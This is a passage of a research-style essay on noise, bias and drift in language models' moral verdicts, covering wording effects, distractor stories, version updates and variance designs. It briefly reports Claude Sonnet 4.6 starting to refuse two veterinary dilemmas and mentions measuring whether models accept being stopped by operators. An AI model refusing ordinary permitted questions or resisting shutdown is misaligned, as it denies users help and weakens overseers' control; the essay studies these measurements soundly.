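| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

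Noise between runs could explain all of DeepSeek's verdict changes after minor edits, but at most about a third of GPT-4.1's. An irrelevant sentence therefore does sometimes change GPT-4.1's verdict.

Retelling the story had a much larger effect, flipping 24.3% of verdicts on average. The researchers retold each post in two ways. One version called the narrator "the main person" and described events neutrally in the third person, which flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept the original first person but removed the Reddit slang and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?", which flipped 21.3%. This suggests that much of the effect does not come from point of view, although the researchers attribute it to that.

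The answer labels also changed in both retellings. For the original posts, the models chose among the forum's own labels, such as "You're the Asshole", while for the retold posts they chose among labels such as "At fault". This changed the question, since someone who forgets a friend's birthday may be at fault without being an asshole. Labels can matter even when their meaning stays the same. *Robustness of Large Language Models in Moral Judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) had already found that models' moral answers were sensitive to how the options were presented. Similarly, the models in the kidney study were much less willing to say that missing the transplant was the patient's own fault than that the patient was responsible for it.

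Other alterations, which added or replaced a sentence to make the narrator look better or worse, flipped 10.8% of verdicts. Sentences such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Having narrators insist that they did nothing wrong backfired, raising that share by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine worsens her anxiety. When he ended by asking whether he was at fault, three of the four models said that nobody was. When he ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead, three of the four blamed him.

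Not all of these changes are errors. If the narrator adds that the other person has "done this kind of thing before", that is evidence, and a careful human judge might also change their mind. The change in the tea example is harder to defend, because the man did the same thing in both versions, though his certainty could be evidence of how he treated her.

Across all the altered posts, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator received any blame. The rest only redistributed the blame, for example from the narrator alone to both parties.

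There is less evidence on plain paraphrases. *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models, including GPT-4, on several paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions. A language model turned each answer into a general rule about right and wrong, and a consistency score measured how similar the rules were across paraphrases. The best model scored 0.681, where 1 means perfect consistency. This score can't be converted into a flip rate, because a model that gives the same verdict for different reasons also loses points.

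Madur compared plain verdicts and found newer models much more stable. Each of the five models gave the same verdict to both versions of at least nine of the ten paraphrased scenarios, with or without reasoning. With only ten pairs, though, a model that scored nine could have a true consistency rate well below 90%.

### Why unstable cases flip easily

When a model's runs disagreed about a post, an alteration was more likely to flip its verdict. Over the 200 posts with 15 runs, the correlation between the runs' normalized entropy and the flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71. Verdicts that blamed nobody or everybody flipped far more often than verdicts that blamed only one party.

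The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities partly explains why verdicts near an even split change more between runs and wordings. Suppose a new wording raises the score of one of two competing answers by 0.5. If that answer started at 50%, its probability rises to 62%, but if it started at 5%, its probability rises only to 8%. The chance that two runs disagree is also largest when the two answers are equally likely.

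The correlation also arises from how the researchers counted flips. For this analysis, a verdict on an altered post counted as a flip if it differed from the verdict in one particular run on the original. When runs on the original disagree with each other, this will happen often even if the alteration has no effect. For example, a 65–35 split between two answers has a normalized entropy of 0.40, and two runs on the same text would disagree 46% of the time. The researchers' fitted curves predict flips in 35% to 55% of cases at that entropy, so disagreement between runs could account for nearly all of them.

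The stable cases are more surprising. At a normalized entropy of 0.05, two runs on the same text would disagree only about 3% of the time, but the curves predict that 15% to 25% of verdicts flip when the text is altered. Most of those flips must come from the alterations. So even if a model gives the same verdict every time it is asked a question, it may give a different one when the question is reworded.

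### Changing the instructions

Changing the instructions around a story can also change the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva normally asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task, changed 22.5%.

GPT-4.1 had the most consistent verdicts across runs, but 39% of its verdicts changed when the instructions moved to the system prompt, compared with 11% for Claude.

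Removing the instructions changed the verdicts most. The models then saw only the post and replied freely, and another model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted their replies into the five answers. The resulting verdicts differed from the original ones 55% of the time, though some of these differences are probably sorting errors. On 59 replies that two people also sorted, GPT-4.1-mini matched one person 48% of the time and the other 56%, while the two people matched each other 68% of the time. All three agreed much more on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator.

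According to the paper's abstract, only 35.7% of the combinations of model and post kept the same verdict across three ways of asking. This figure appears to include the replies without instructions. Across the three formats that gave the models a list of labels, 59% to 68% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model.

The sample also makes verdicts look less stable than they would be on the forum as a whole. These comparisons used 1,200 original and altered posts, chosen so that GPT-4.1 had given each of four verdicts equally often. The most stable verdict, that the other party was at fault, therefore made up only a quarter of the sample, compared with 56% of verdicts on the full set. The researchers conclude that the way of asking matters more than anything else they varied, but this conclusion depends on the free-form replies. Rearranging the instructions flipped slightly fewer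 verdicts than retelling the story did, even on this less stable sample.

Reasoning before answering made little difference to how consistent verdicts were across the three labelled formats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three for 67.8% of posts without its reasoning mode and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek V3 did so for 58.6%, and R1, the reasoning model built from it, for 61.3%. Reasoning models often rechecked their conclusions, mostly on contested posts. When a model rechecked under all three formats, its verdicts agreed 38% of the time, compared with 76% when it never rechecked.

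In Madur's experiment, turning on reasoning changed only 1% to 9% of the models' verdicts. It changed the ethical theory the models said they were applying, such as utilitarianism, in 9% to 19% of scenarios.

### Irrelevant text in place of mood

Tiredness and bad temper can cause occasion noise in people. A model starts each run without either, but it does read whatever text comes before the question. The closest equivalent for a model is irrelevant text, such as an earlier topic in the same chat.

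Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this comparison in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They cite studies in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. To test models, they collected 60 "moral distractors" (30 short stories and 30 pictures), divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. In one unpleasant story, a drunk stranger who smells of urine grabs your sleeve at a train station. In a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party. They put a distractor before a moral question and joined the two with the word "Later".

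One set of questions, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, had obvious answers. The researchers calculated the probability that each model would choose the action that follows a common moral rule, averaging over both orders of the options. Because they used probabilities instead of sampled answers, random sampling did not affect the results.

Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, chose the moral action 96% of the time without a story and 67% of the time after an unpleasant one. The paper's headline figure, a shift of roughly 30 points, comes from this result. But the model also fell to 76% after a neutral story and 75% after a pleasant one, so about 20 points of the drop came from adding any story and only about nine from its unpleasantness. The emotional effect is clearer in Qwen3 4B, which scored 98% without a story, 99% after a neutral one and 86% after an unpleasant one. GPT-4.1,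 the only large model in the experiment, stayed at about 99% or above throughout.

GPT-4.1 was less steady when it judged other people's everyday actions. It gave "wrong" an average probability of 29% without a distractor, 35% after neutral stories and 33% after unpleasant ones, so again the mood of the story wasn't the main influence. Unpleasant stories didn't always make models harsher. On a set of Reddit posts, Qwen3 4B's probability of blaming the narrator alone fell from 49% to 22% after neutral stories and to 12% after unpleasant ones.

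Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it increased the effect in two of the small models. Letting them reason first reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. In one case, Qwen3 4B reasoned that a bad experience with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and tried to work out what the user would probably do. The question was "Which of the following would you do?", so the model was partly predicting behaviour instead of judging it. Pictures, which the researchers tried on two small models, generally had weaker effects than stories and shifted the probability of the moral action by at most about 2.2 points.

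*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, January 2026) seems to show the opposite. Chun and Elkins had eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, make decisions about loans, grade appeals and emergency care under explicit rules. In one case, the rules required a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant had 672. Some prompts added a moving account of the applicant's hardship, and others added a neutral passage of the same length on a topic such as a botanical garden.

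The emotional accounts changed the approval rate by an average of −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). In matched comparisons, 2.9% of individual decisions differed between the emotional and neutral versions. When a relevant fact changed, such as the credit score rising to 700, the models responded correctly in 82% of cases, so they weren't simply repeating themselves. Removing the instructions to ignore the hardship story made no significant difference.

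The two studies are compatible, because a credit score of 672 is below 680 however sad the applicant's story is, whereas a moral dilemma usually has no rule that settles it. Chun and Elkins also tried three cases with vaguer criteria. One, which depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", showed a shift of 8 points in the applicant's favour, but the confidence interval ran from −1.5 to +17.9, so the shift could be chance.

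Chun and Elkins also made a different comparison, between emotional and neutral text, so their measure would miss the dominant effect in Llama 3.2 3B, where adding even a neutral story lowered the score by 20 points. Their result is good evidence that current models can apply a clear rule despite an emotional appeal, but weak evidence about how they handle open moral questions.

### When wording is noise and when it is bias

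In Chun and Elkins's experiment, 45% of the changed decisions moved in the applicant's favour and 55% moved against, so the changes added noise but barely moved the average. In the Reddit experiment, the changes mostly favoured the narrator. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38% of cases when they had to start with a label, but in only 9% when they replied freely without instructions. Across all the changes of instructions, 1,715 verdicts flipped from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 395 flipped the other way.

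Whether a wording effect acts as noise or as bias depends on who chooses the wording. Suppose an act is in fact acceptable, and a model calls it "wrong" in 10% of runs under wording A and in 50% of runs under wording B. With "wrong" as 1 and "acceptable" as 0, the error equation gives these results:

| Choice of wording | Bias² | Noise² | Share of verdicts mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users pick A or B at random | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
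| Everyone gets A | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Everyone gets B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When users choose a wording at random, the noise² of 0.21 has two parts. Variation between runs of the same wording contributes 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. The difference between the wordings contributes 0.2², or 0.04, because each wording's rate of "wrong" is 0.2 away from the average of 0.3.

A developer who uses one wording for everyone removes that 0.04 of noise, but the wording's lean then becomes part of the bias. If the developer doesn't know which wording is better, the expected risk of a mistaken "wrong" is still 30%, the average of 10% and 50%. Two people with the same problem no longer get different verdicts because they phrased it differently, but if the developer chooses wording B, everyone faces the 50% risk.

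Users phrase their own stories, and the company that runs the service writes the system prompt. If the company asks for a label first, narrators may all get more blame than they would in an ordinary chat. The Reddit experiment shows that the two formats blame narrators at different rates, so they can't both be right on average. It can't show which one is biased, because nobody knows what share of narrators deserve blame.

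People's wording doesn't vary purely by chance. Someone who always writes defensively, or in a dialect the model handles differently, will get verdicts affected by that wording every time. This is a consistent bias for that person or group, even though it counts as noise when measured across all users.

A researcher who tests a model with a single prompt is in the same position as the developer who fixes one wording. Repeated runs will show how much verdicts vary under that prompt (0.09 or 0.25 in the example) but not between prompts, so the bias from that prompt will look like the model's own moral view.

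## What happens to moral verdicts when the model version changes?

Someone who asks a chatbot a moral question in June and again in August may get a different verdict because the company has changed something. It may have announced a new version, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of Sonnet 4.5. It may have changed the model but kept the name, since providers can reassign some names to newer models. Or it may have kept the model but changed the software that serves it, such as the filter that blocks unsafe requests. An outsider sees only the answers, which vary from run to run even when nothing has changed.

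### Telling a change from noise

Suppose the old version calls an act "wrong" with probability p and the new one does so with probability q. Two runs of the same version then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) for the old one and 2q(1 − q) for the new one, while one run of each will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two figures from the third gives:

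disagreement between versions − average disagreement within versions = (p − q)²

The flip rate between two model versions is hard to interpret without the flip rates between runs of each version. Suppose the old version judges an act wrong in 60% of runs. If the new version does too, 48% of verdicts will flip between versions although nothing has changed. If the new version judges the act wrong in 80% of runs, only 44% will flip. But two runs of the old version differ 48% of the time and two runs of the new one 32%, an average of 40%, so the change between versions accounts for the other 4 points (the square of the 0.2 difference in rates).

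In an early study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that they also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, which was 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

Kaplan's own instrument, published in October 2026, starts with this check. It measures dispositions, such as whether a model accepts being stopped by its operator. Two of its question sets contain 30 questions each, in six paraphrases, and another model labels every answer as aligned or not. Drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers. Every model answers every question twice, and any difference between the two runs must be noise. On one question set, the percentages from the two runs typically differed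 by about 3 points across 40 combinations of model and settings. The 95% confidence interval wrongly indicated a change in two of the 40, as expected by chance.

Kaplan then calculates the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time. This is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for statistical significance and 0.84 for the 80% detection rate. It was about 3 to 11 points on the 30-question sets, and 11 to 23 points on a set of 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. The smallest detectable drift depends on the model because nearly unanimous answers vary less. The variance is 0.05 for a model that gives the aligned answer 95% of the time and 0.23 for one that gives it 63% of the time. Detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions. A better scorer would help little, since the scorer caused only 2% to 16% of the variability.

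Readings of one unchanged model also differed by up to about 3 points between servers, so a difference of that size between two dates may come from the servers.

Kaplan tested two small open models and deliberately changed them by training them on harmful advice, so the resolution figures don't carry over directly to moral verdicts or to companies' updates. But the experiments show that averaging scores or testing only with reasoning on can hide a change. In a preliminary run, the average over seven dispositions fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while one of the seven fell by about 18. A Qwen model whose training data was three-quarters harmful advice shifted by 1 point when it reasoned before answering, but by 30 points with reasoning off.

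### Changes behind an unchanged name

Huang sent three models exactly the same moral questions again after days or weeks, at a temperature of 1 and with reasoning off. The last column shows the change in the models' average preference for breaking a moral rule for the greater good, on a scale from −1 to +1.

| Model | Time between collections | Answers that matched | Change in average preference |
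|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 weeks | 97.5% | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 weeks | 98.8% | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3 to 14 days | 85.6% | +0.001 |

Luna changed about one answer in seven, but its average stayed the same. Huang attributes the changes to ordinary sampling at temperature 1, and a model that departed from its usual answer in 8% of runs would produce about this many changes. If Luna had been drifting, we would also expect less agreement after a longer gap, but agreement was 82.5% after about three days and 85.7% after about two weeks, though the three-day figure rests on only 126 pairs of answers. The Claude figures may slightly overstate those models' consistency, because a model that leans toward the word "no" whatever the question is more likely to repeat its answers.

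Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed between June and August 2026, although its name stayed the same. Huang compared its answers from the two months on 768 matched trials. When asked for a low amount of reasoning, it wrote 279 characters in June and none in August. Its tendency to favour an option because of its position roughly halved, although that estimate rests on only 11 groups of questions. The effect of asking whether it "opposed" an action instead of whether it "approved" stayed the same to three decimal places. The model also began refusing two veterinary dilemmas, which someone who wanted a verdict on them would notice more than any shift in probabilities.

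Anthropic says in its documentation that it does not update the weights, the numbers set during training, under an existing model name. It may still change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and it says these changes produce "minor differences". If the weights did not change, Sonnet 4.6 belongs with the changes in serving conditions, but customers cannot inspect the weights to confirm this. Other model names come with no such promise. OpenAI, for example, can point the name ChatGPT-5 at updated models. In a study that Kaplan describes, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

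Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used GPT-4o to judge another AI system's work and measured how strongly the habits that system learned on one kind of task affected its work on another. The effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, under the same dated model name. This difference is far too large to be noise, but its cause is uncertain. Liu concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. However, the requests had gone through a reseller, and when Liu repeated the test through a different service on 27 June, the effect was 0.99. A fault or model substitution at the reseller would explain the results at least as well as an update by OpenAI.

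### Changes between announced versions

*Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (Naser, 2026) tracked changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kaplan points out that Naser's study and others like it don't report the smallest change they could detect. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used a questionnaire on moral concerns to compare models with a nationally representative sample of people. Models differed from the human sample and from one another, and the differences grew with capability, so successive versions don't seem to be converging on one moral outlook.

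Huang's data let us compare three versions of Claude Sonnet on 18 individual dilemmas. Each model rated how acceptable two courses of action were, in 24 differently worded forms, which gave each dilemma a score from −1 (follow the moral rule) to +1 (break it for the greater good). Huang ran Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 both with reasoning off and with reasoning set to low, but at the low setting the models wrote no reasoning in at least 96% of calls. The two settings are therefore nearly a repeat of the same measurement, and comparing them gives a rough test of the noise.

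| Comparison | Change in the average score | Average size of change per dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, near-repeat | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Sonnet 5, near-repeat | +0.02 | 0.04 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | +0.01 | 0.16 |
| Sonnet 4.6 to 5 | −0.09 | 0.17 |

From Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the average verdict hardly changed, but verdicts on individual dilemmas changed about seven times as much as in the near-repeat. One verdict went from +0.34 to −0.22 and another from −0.18 to +0.28. The difference between these two versions is therefore nearly all pattern noise, with very little level noise.

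Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tests this more formally in a study of essay marking, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Twelve models marked student essays, most marking each essay three times, and Sunkavalli compared five pairs of versions by the difference in their marks on each essay. If two versions were equally strict, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so reversing the signs at random shows how large an average shift chance can produce. Sunkavalli set the threshold from these chance shifts and adjusted it for testing several pairs at once. All five pairs exceeded it, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. The comparisons cannot separate the effects of new weights from those of changes in the serving software.

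Sunkavalli also recommends marking a small fixed set of essays on a schedule. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest shift would have needed about 100. A fixed set of dilemmas could detect shifts in moral verdicts in the same way, and it would need no right answers because the comparison is with the earlier version. But a test of average strictness would have missed the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, so a monitor would also have to compare the verdicts on each dilemma with those from repeated runs of the same dilemma.

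### Newer models are more decisive

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, found that newer and larger models gave more consistent verdicts. In November 2025, they gave 22 models 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. Each model answered every dilemma 60 times at a temperature of 1, in three question formats and with the options in both orders. On many dilemmas, older models such as Llama 2 7B chose the rule-breaking action in 25% to 75% of runs. Newer and larger models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.1, chose it almost always or almost never on most dilemmas. At most companies, newer models also followed the rule more often than older ones.

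More extreme rates mean less variation between runs. The 60 runs mix both option orders, so a rate near 50% can come from a model whose answers vary or from one that always picks the first option. A rate near 0% or 100% leaves little room for either inconsistency. This is an inference from the rates, since Sauter and Schirmer did not measure variation between runs separately.

The trend doesn't show that newer models judge better. Sauter and Schirmer think it probably comes from training on people's preferences, which penalises noncommittal answers. Such training can make a model firmer without making it right. Gemini 3 Flash scored one of Huang's dilemmas, based on events in Rwanda, at +0.99, while GPT-5.6-Luna scored it at −0.99. Each model's score barely changed with the wording. Unless the dilemma has two acceptable answers, one of the models is badly wrong despite being consistent.

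DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 were rarely undecided on the basic dilemmas, but they often reversed their choice when an added sentence described the benefits of breaking the rule or the victims' suffering.

### A new judge, a change of mind or a correction?

So far, we have treated each version as a separate judge, which makes disagreement between versions level noise or pattern noise. But companies often present a new version as the same assistant, improved. On that view, a different verdict means the same judge has changed its verdict, and the change is noise only if there was no good reason for it. The change could also be a correction, but we can call it that only if we have a standard by which the old verdict was mistaken.

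Suppose Ana asks a chatbot in June whether it is wrong to keep quiet about a colleague who takes office supplies, and it answers "wrong". She asks again in August, and it answers "acceptable". If nobody has told her about an update, she can't explain the difference. For her this is occasion noise, whether the cause was a random draw, a new router or a new model. If she knows that the version changed, she can treat the August answer as a second opinion.

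The developer knows which versions gave the two answers and may have intended the change. If it has published rules for the model, it can call the change a correction only in cases where it has checked that the new verdicts fit those rules better. But training meant to stop a model from moralising about office supplies may also shift its verdicts on assisted dying, and an average score may not reveal that shift.

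Even a better model version creates a problem for an institution that must treat like cases alike. Suppose a university uses a model to judge minor misconduct, and the old version calls an acceptable act "wrong" in 90% of runs, while the new one does so in 20%. Two students who did the same thing would get different verdicts 18% of the time if the old version judged both, but 74% of the time if one was judged before the update and the other after it. The student judged later benefits from the correction, and the one judged earlier can fairly ask why it came too late.

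The university could rejudge the earlier cases with the new version, which would extend the correction to everyone. If it hasn't yet established that the new version is better, it could keep using the old one until it has decided all the cases from the same term. That works only if the provider keeps the old version available. In Sunkavalli's study, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 as a "legacy" model after it had marked all the Portuguese essays, so it never marked the English ones.

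## How can noise be measured fairly in models and people?

Suppose the university wants to know whether a model would be noisier than the staff who now judge misconduct. It gives one file to 20 staff members, and 14 of them call the act "wrong". It then runs the model 20 times on the same file and gets "wrong" 14 times. The splits match, but the model's split comes from variation between runs of the same model, while the staff's may come entirely from disagreement between people who would each give the same answer every time.

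The human equivalent of the model's 20 runs would be one staff member judging the file 20 times with no memory of the earlier verdicts. The university could instead compare the 20 staff members with 20 different models.

A model learned from the writing of a great many people, so each run on a single file can be treated like asking one of them at random. The comparison fails when there are several files. A strict staff member tends to be strict on every file, so her verdict on the first helps to predict her verdict on the second. The model's seventh run on the first file has no such link to its seventh run on the second, because each run is a fresh request. We could therefore shuffle the run numbers without losing anything, while shuffling the names of the staff would destroy the evidence about who is strict. A run becomes more like a respondent only if the model answers a whole set of questions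 in one chat, where it can read its earlier answers.

Averaging 100 people's verdicts smooths out both their individual quirks and their moods, but averaging 100 runs of one model smooths out only the random variation between runs. Any quirk of the model itself, such as a lean toward the word "no", remains.

### One run for each person

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) treated each run of a model as the counterpart of one person. They took 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole with 51,776 verdicts from commenters, an average of 32 per dilemma, and coded each verdict as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". They ran each model once for every human verdict, at a temperature of 1, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the commenters' share. If 60% of commenters accepted an act and 90% of runs did, the gap was 0.30.

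The best single models were OpenAI's, with an average gap of 0.25, while Claude models averaged 0.28. The gap was small where commenters nearly all agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, it reached about 0.34 for OpenAI's models, which often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

This comparison shows how well a model reproduces the range of opinion on the forum, which matters to someone who wants to hear more than one side or who uses a model to predict what people will think. The comparison doesn't show whether the model is noisier than a person. A model could close the gap only by becoming noisier. On a dilemma that splits commenters evenly, it would have to contradict itself in half of all pairs of runs, even if every commenter would always repeat their own verdict.

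Part of the gap also has nothing to do with moral judgment. If the commenters and the model both had an underlying rate of 50%, samples of 32 verdicts from each would still differ by about 0.10 on average. The commenters also judged the original posts, while the models judged versions rewritten by GPT-4o-mini. The researchers had it remove the forum's language and structure so that the models wouldn't recognise the forum. A similar retelling flipped about a quarter of verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment.

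### Panels and personas

A set of different models resembles a group of people more closely than a single model does. When Russo and colleagues spread the runs over a panel of their models, the gap fell to 0.22, the smallest they found by sampling alone.

Nobody knows what population a panel of models represents. Researchers can draw people at random from a country, but they pick models by hand from a few companies, whose training texts overlap. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) treated seven AI essay markers as a random sample from all possible markers, although four of them were versions of ChatGPT. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) instead treats models as fixed, because researchers usually choose them deliberately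 and don't want to generalise to a wider population. Results then apply only to the models tested. This is the safer approach for moral verdicts, at least until someone can define what a random model would be.

Another substitute for a population is one model playing many characters. Costa and colleagues had each of 15 models play 100 characters and measured how much the average ratings on the moral questionnaire differed among them. The models' standard deviations ranged from 0.66 to 1.04 points on the 0-to-5 scale. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the spread among characters was 0.75 points and the repeat noise only about 0.01, so nearly all of its variation came from the character descriptions.

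A persona is a passage in the prompt, and whoever writes it controls how much the answers vary, so 100 personas are not equivalent to 100 human judges. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) had five models judge a physician who either reported fraudulent billing or kept silent. The prompts gave the models 200 demographic profiles per condition, matched to human samples. A difference of almost 16 years in the persona's age changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points on a six-point scale, and usually by less than 0.10. In the Reddit comparison by Russo and colleagues, personas with an age and a gender also did slightly worse than plain prompts to OpenAI's models. Detailed characters can make a model's answers vary widely, while demographic labels hardly change them, so neither spread measures how much a group of people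 would vary. Persona effects are better counted as wording effects within one model.

### Separating the sources of variation

A simple variance model makes the comparison more exact. It treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + case + judge + judge-by-case + occasion

The case term is how much worse than average an act seems to the judges as a group. The variance of the judge term is the square of level noise, the variance of the judge-by-case term is the square of stable pattern noise, and the variance of the occasion term is the square of occasion noise. If the terms are independent, their variances add. Variance between cases isn't noise, because judges should give different ratings to different acts.

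In most surveys, each person rates each case only once, so the results, like the table of criminal sentences, can't separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise. Suppose a set of ratings has a variance of 4 after we subtract the case and judge averages. That variance could come from people's strong, lasting views about particular cases or from wavering from day to day. A second round of ratings lets us separate the two. If the differences between each person's two ratings of the same case have a variance of 2, each rating contributes half of that, so the occasion variance is 1. The remaining 3 is the variance of stable pattern noise.

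Researchers who study taste have used this design with people. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, for example, people rated artworks and faces in two sessions. The analysis included terms for judges, pictures, sessions and each pair of these, so it could also detect a general shift in ratings between sessions. The judge term needs careful interpretation because, according to *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, a person with high average ratings may find more voices attractive or may just prefer the top of the scale. Level noise in moral ratings may likewise combine differences in harshness with differences in how judges use the scale.

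If the only judge is one model with one prompt, its harshness and quirks affect every answer, so there is no variance between judges to estimate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how easily a standard statistic can hide this. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists and made mistakes on 4.7% of the points. A common measure of internal consistency, which reflects how well the checklist points agree in ranking the answers, was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. It would therefore be wrong to read 0.52 as Haiku's reliability, since a judge that made no mistakes would get the same low score.

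Zhu raised the statistic from 0.01 to 0.68 in simulations by making the science answers differ more in quality, while keeping the error rate the same. A low figure for people and a high one for a model may therefore mean only that the model saw a more varied set of cases. Variances in rating points are easier to compare, as long as both groups judged the same cases on the same scale.

### Deciding what to repeat

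Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, extends the variance model to any source of variation that researchers can deliberately change, such as the wording or the day. Researchers first run a generalizability study, often a small pilot, in which they vary several sources together and estimate how much variance each contributes. They then use those estimates in a decision study to calculate how precise other designs would be. Song and colleagues applied the theory to 120 essays marked by two people and seven AI systems, because an ordinary correlation between markers would have mixed disagreement among markers with differences among tasks.

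Leaving out a few terms from the version that Messing uses for language models, the formula for a decision study is:

variance of the average = case/N + wording/V + judge/M + case-by-judge/(N × M) + repeat/(N × V × M × R)

Each word stands for a variance from the pilot. N, V and M are the numbers of cases, wordings and judges, and R is the number of runs for each combination. The formula divides each variance by the number of separate draws the design averages over.

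Suppose we want to estimate how often, on average, models like these answer "wrong" on dilemmas like these. In an invented pilot, the variances are 0.06 for cases, 0.004 for wordings, 0.01 for judges, 0.04 for case-by-judge and 0.05 for repeats. The table compares a small design with three ways of making it ten times larger.

| Design | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases, 1 wording, 1 judge, 1 run each | 50 | 0.130 |
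| 10 runs each instead of 1 | 500 | 0.127 |
| 500 cases instead of 50 | 500 | 0.120 |
| 2 wordings and 5 judges instead of 1 of each | 500 | 0.074 |

The extra runs achieve almost nothing because they reduce only the last term, which was already small.

In April 2026, Messing reported a similar pattern in real applications. The choice of judge usually mattered most, and temperature and repeats much less. In one application, three models judged whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. Differences between the judges' averages accounted for 44% of the variance of the overall result, and differences in how they judged particular responses accounted for another 17%. Wording alone and repeats each contributed less than 0.5%, but wording effects that differed between judges contributed 12%. Using three judges and three wordings reduced the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of using one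 of each. A design with five wordings and eight repeats reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

None of Messing's applications used moral dilemmas, and the ranking depends on the task. In a multiple-choice exam scored with an answer key instead of a judge model, most of the variance came from the questions, so adding questions was the best first step.

Repeats contributed little because Messing was estimating an average over many responses, and noise from separate runs mostly cancels in an average. But repeat noise was large for individual responses, and someone who asks a chatbot one moral question gets a single run with all of its noise. Researchers who want to measure occasion noise also have to repeat the question, because no other data contain it.

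The variance due to wording also depends on what counts as the same question. Messing tried five wordings of the exam but dropped one that omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, because many replies were cut off before reaching an answer. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance related to wording from under 3% to 70%. The Reddit retellings had a similar problem, because their answer labels changed along with the story.

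### Converting between measures

Published figures for consistency often count different things. Suppose a judge gives the less common of two verdicts one time in ten on every case. We could describe this judge in at least four ways:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers that depart from the judge's usual verdict | 10% |
| Chance that two answers differ | 18% |
| Chance that three answers are not all the same | 27% |
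| Chance that 20 answers are not all the same | 88% |

Pairwise disagreement, the chance that two answers to the same question differ, is the best measure for comparing noise in models and people. It doesn't grow with the number of runs, and researchers can calculate it for people who answer only twice.

If there are only two possible verdicts, dividing three-run disagreement by 1.5 gives pairwise disagreement. Three answers that are not all the same must split 2–1, so two of the three possible pairs disagree. The ratio is the same however likely each verdict is, so it also holds for an average over different cases. DeepSeek V3's three-run disagreement of 13.4% on the Reddit posts becomes 8.9%, and GPT-4.1's 3.9% becomes 2.6%.

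The Reddit experiment allowed five verdicts, so three runs could give three different answers, and all three pairs would then disagree. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded 40 of the 2,939 posts from their later comparisons because of such splits. Accounting for these splits would raise the converted figures by at most about half a percentage point.

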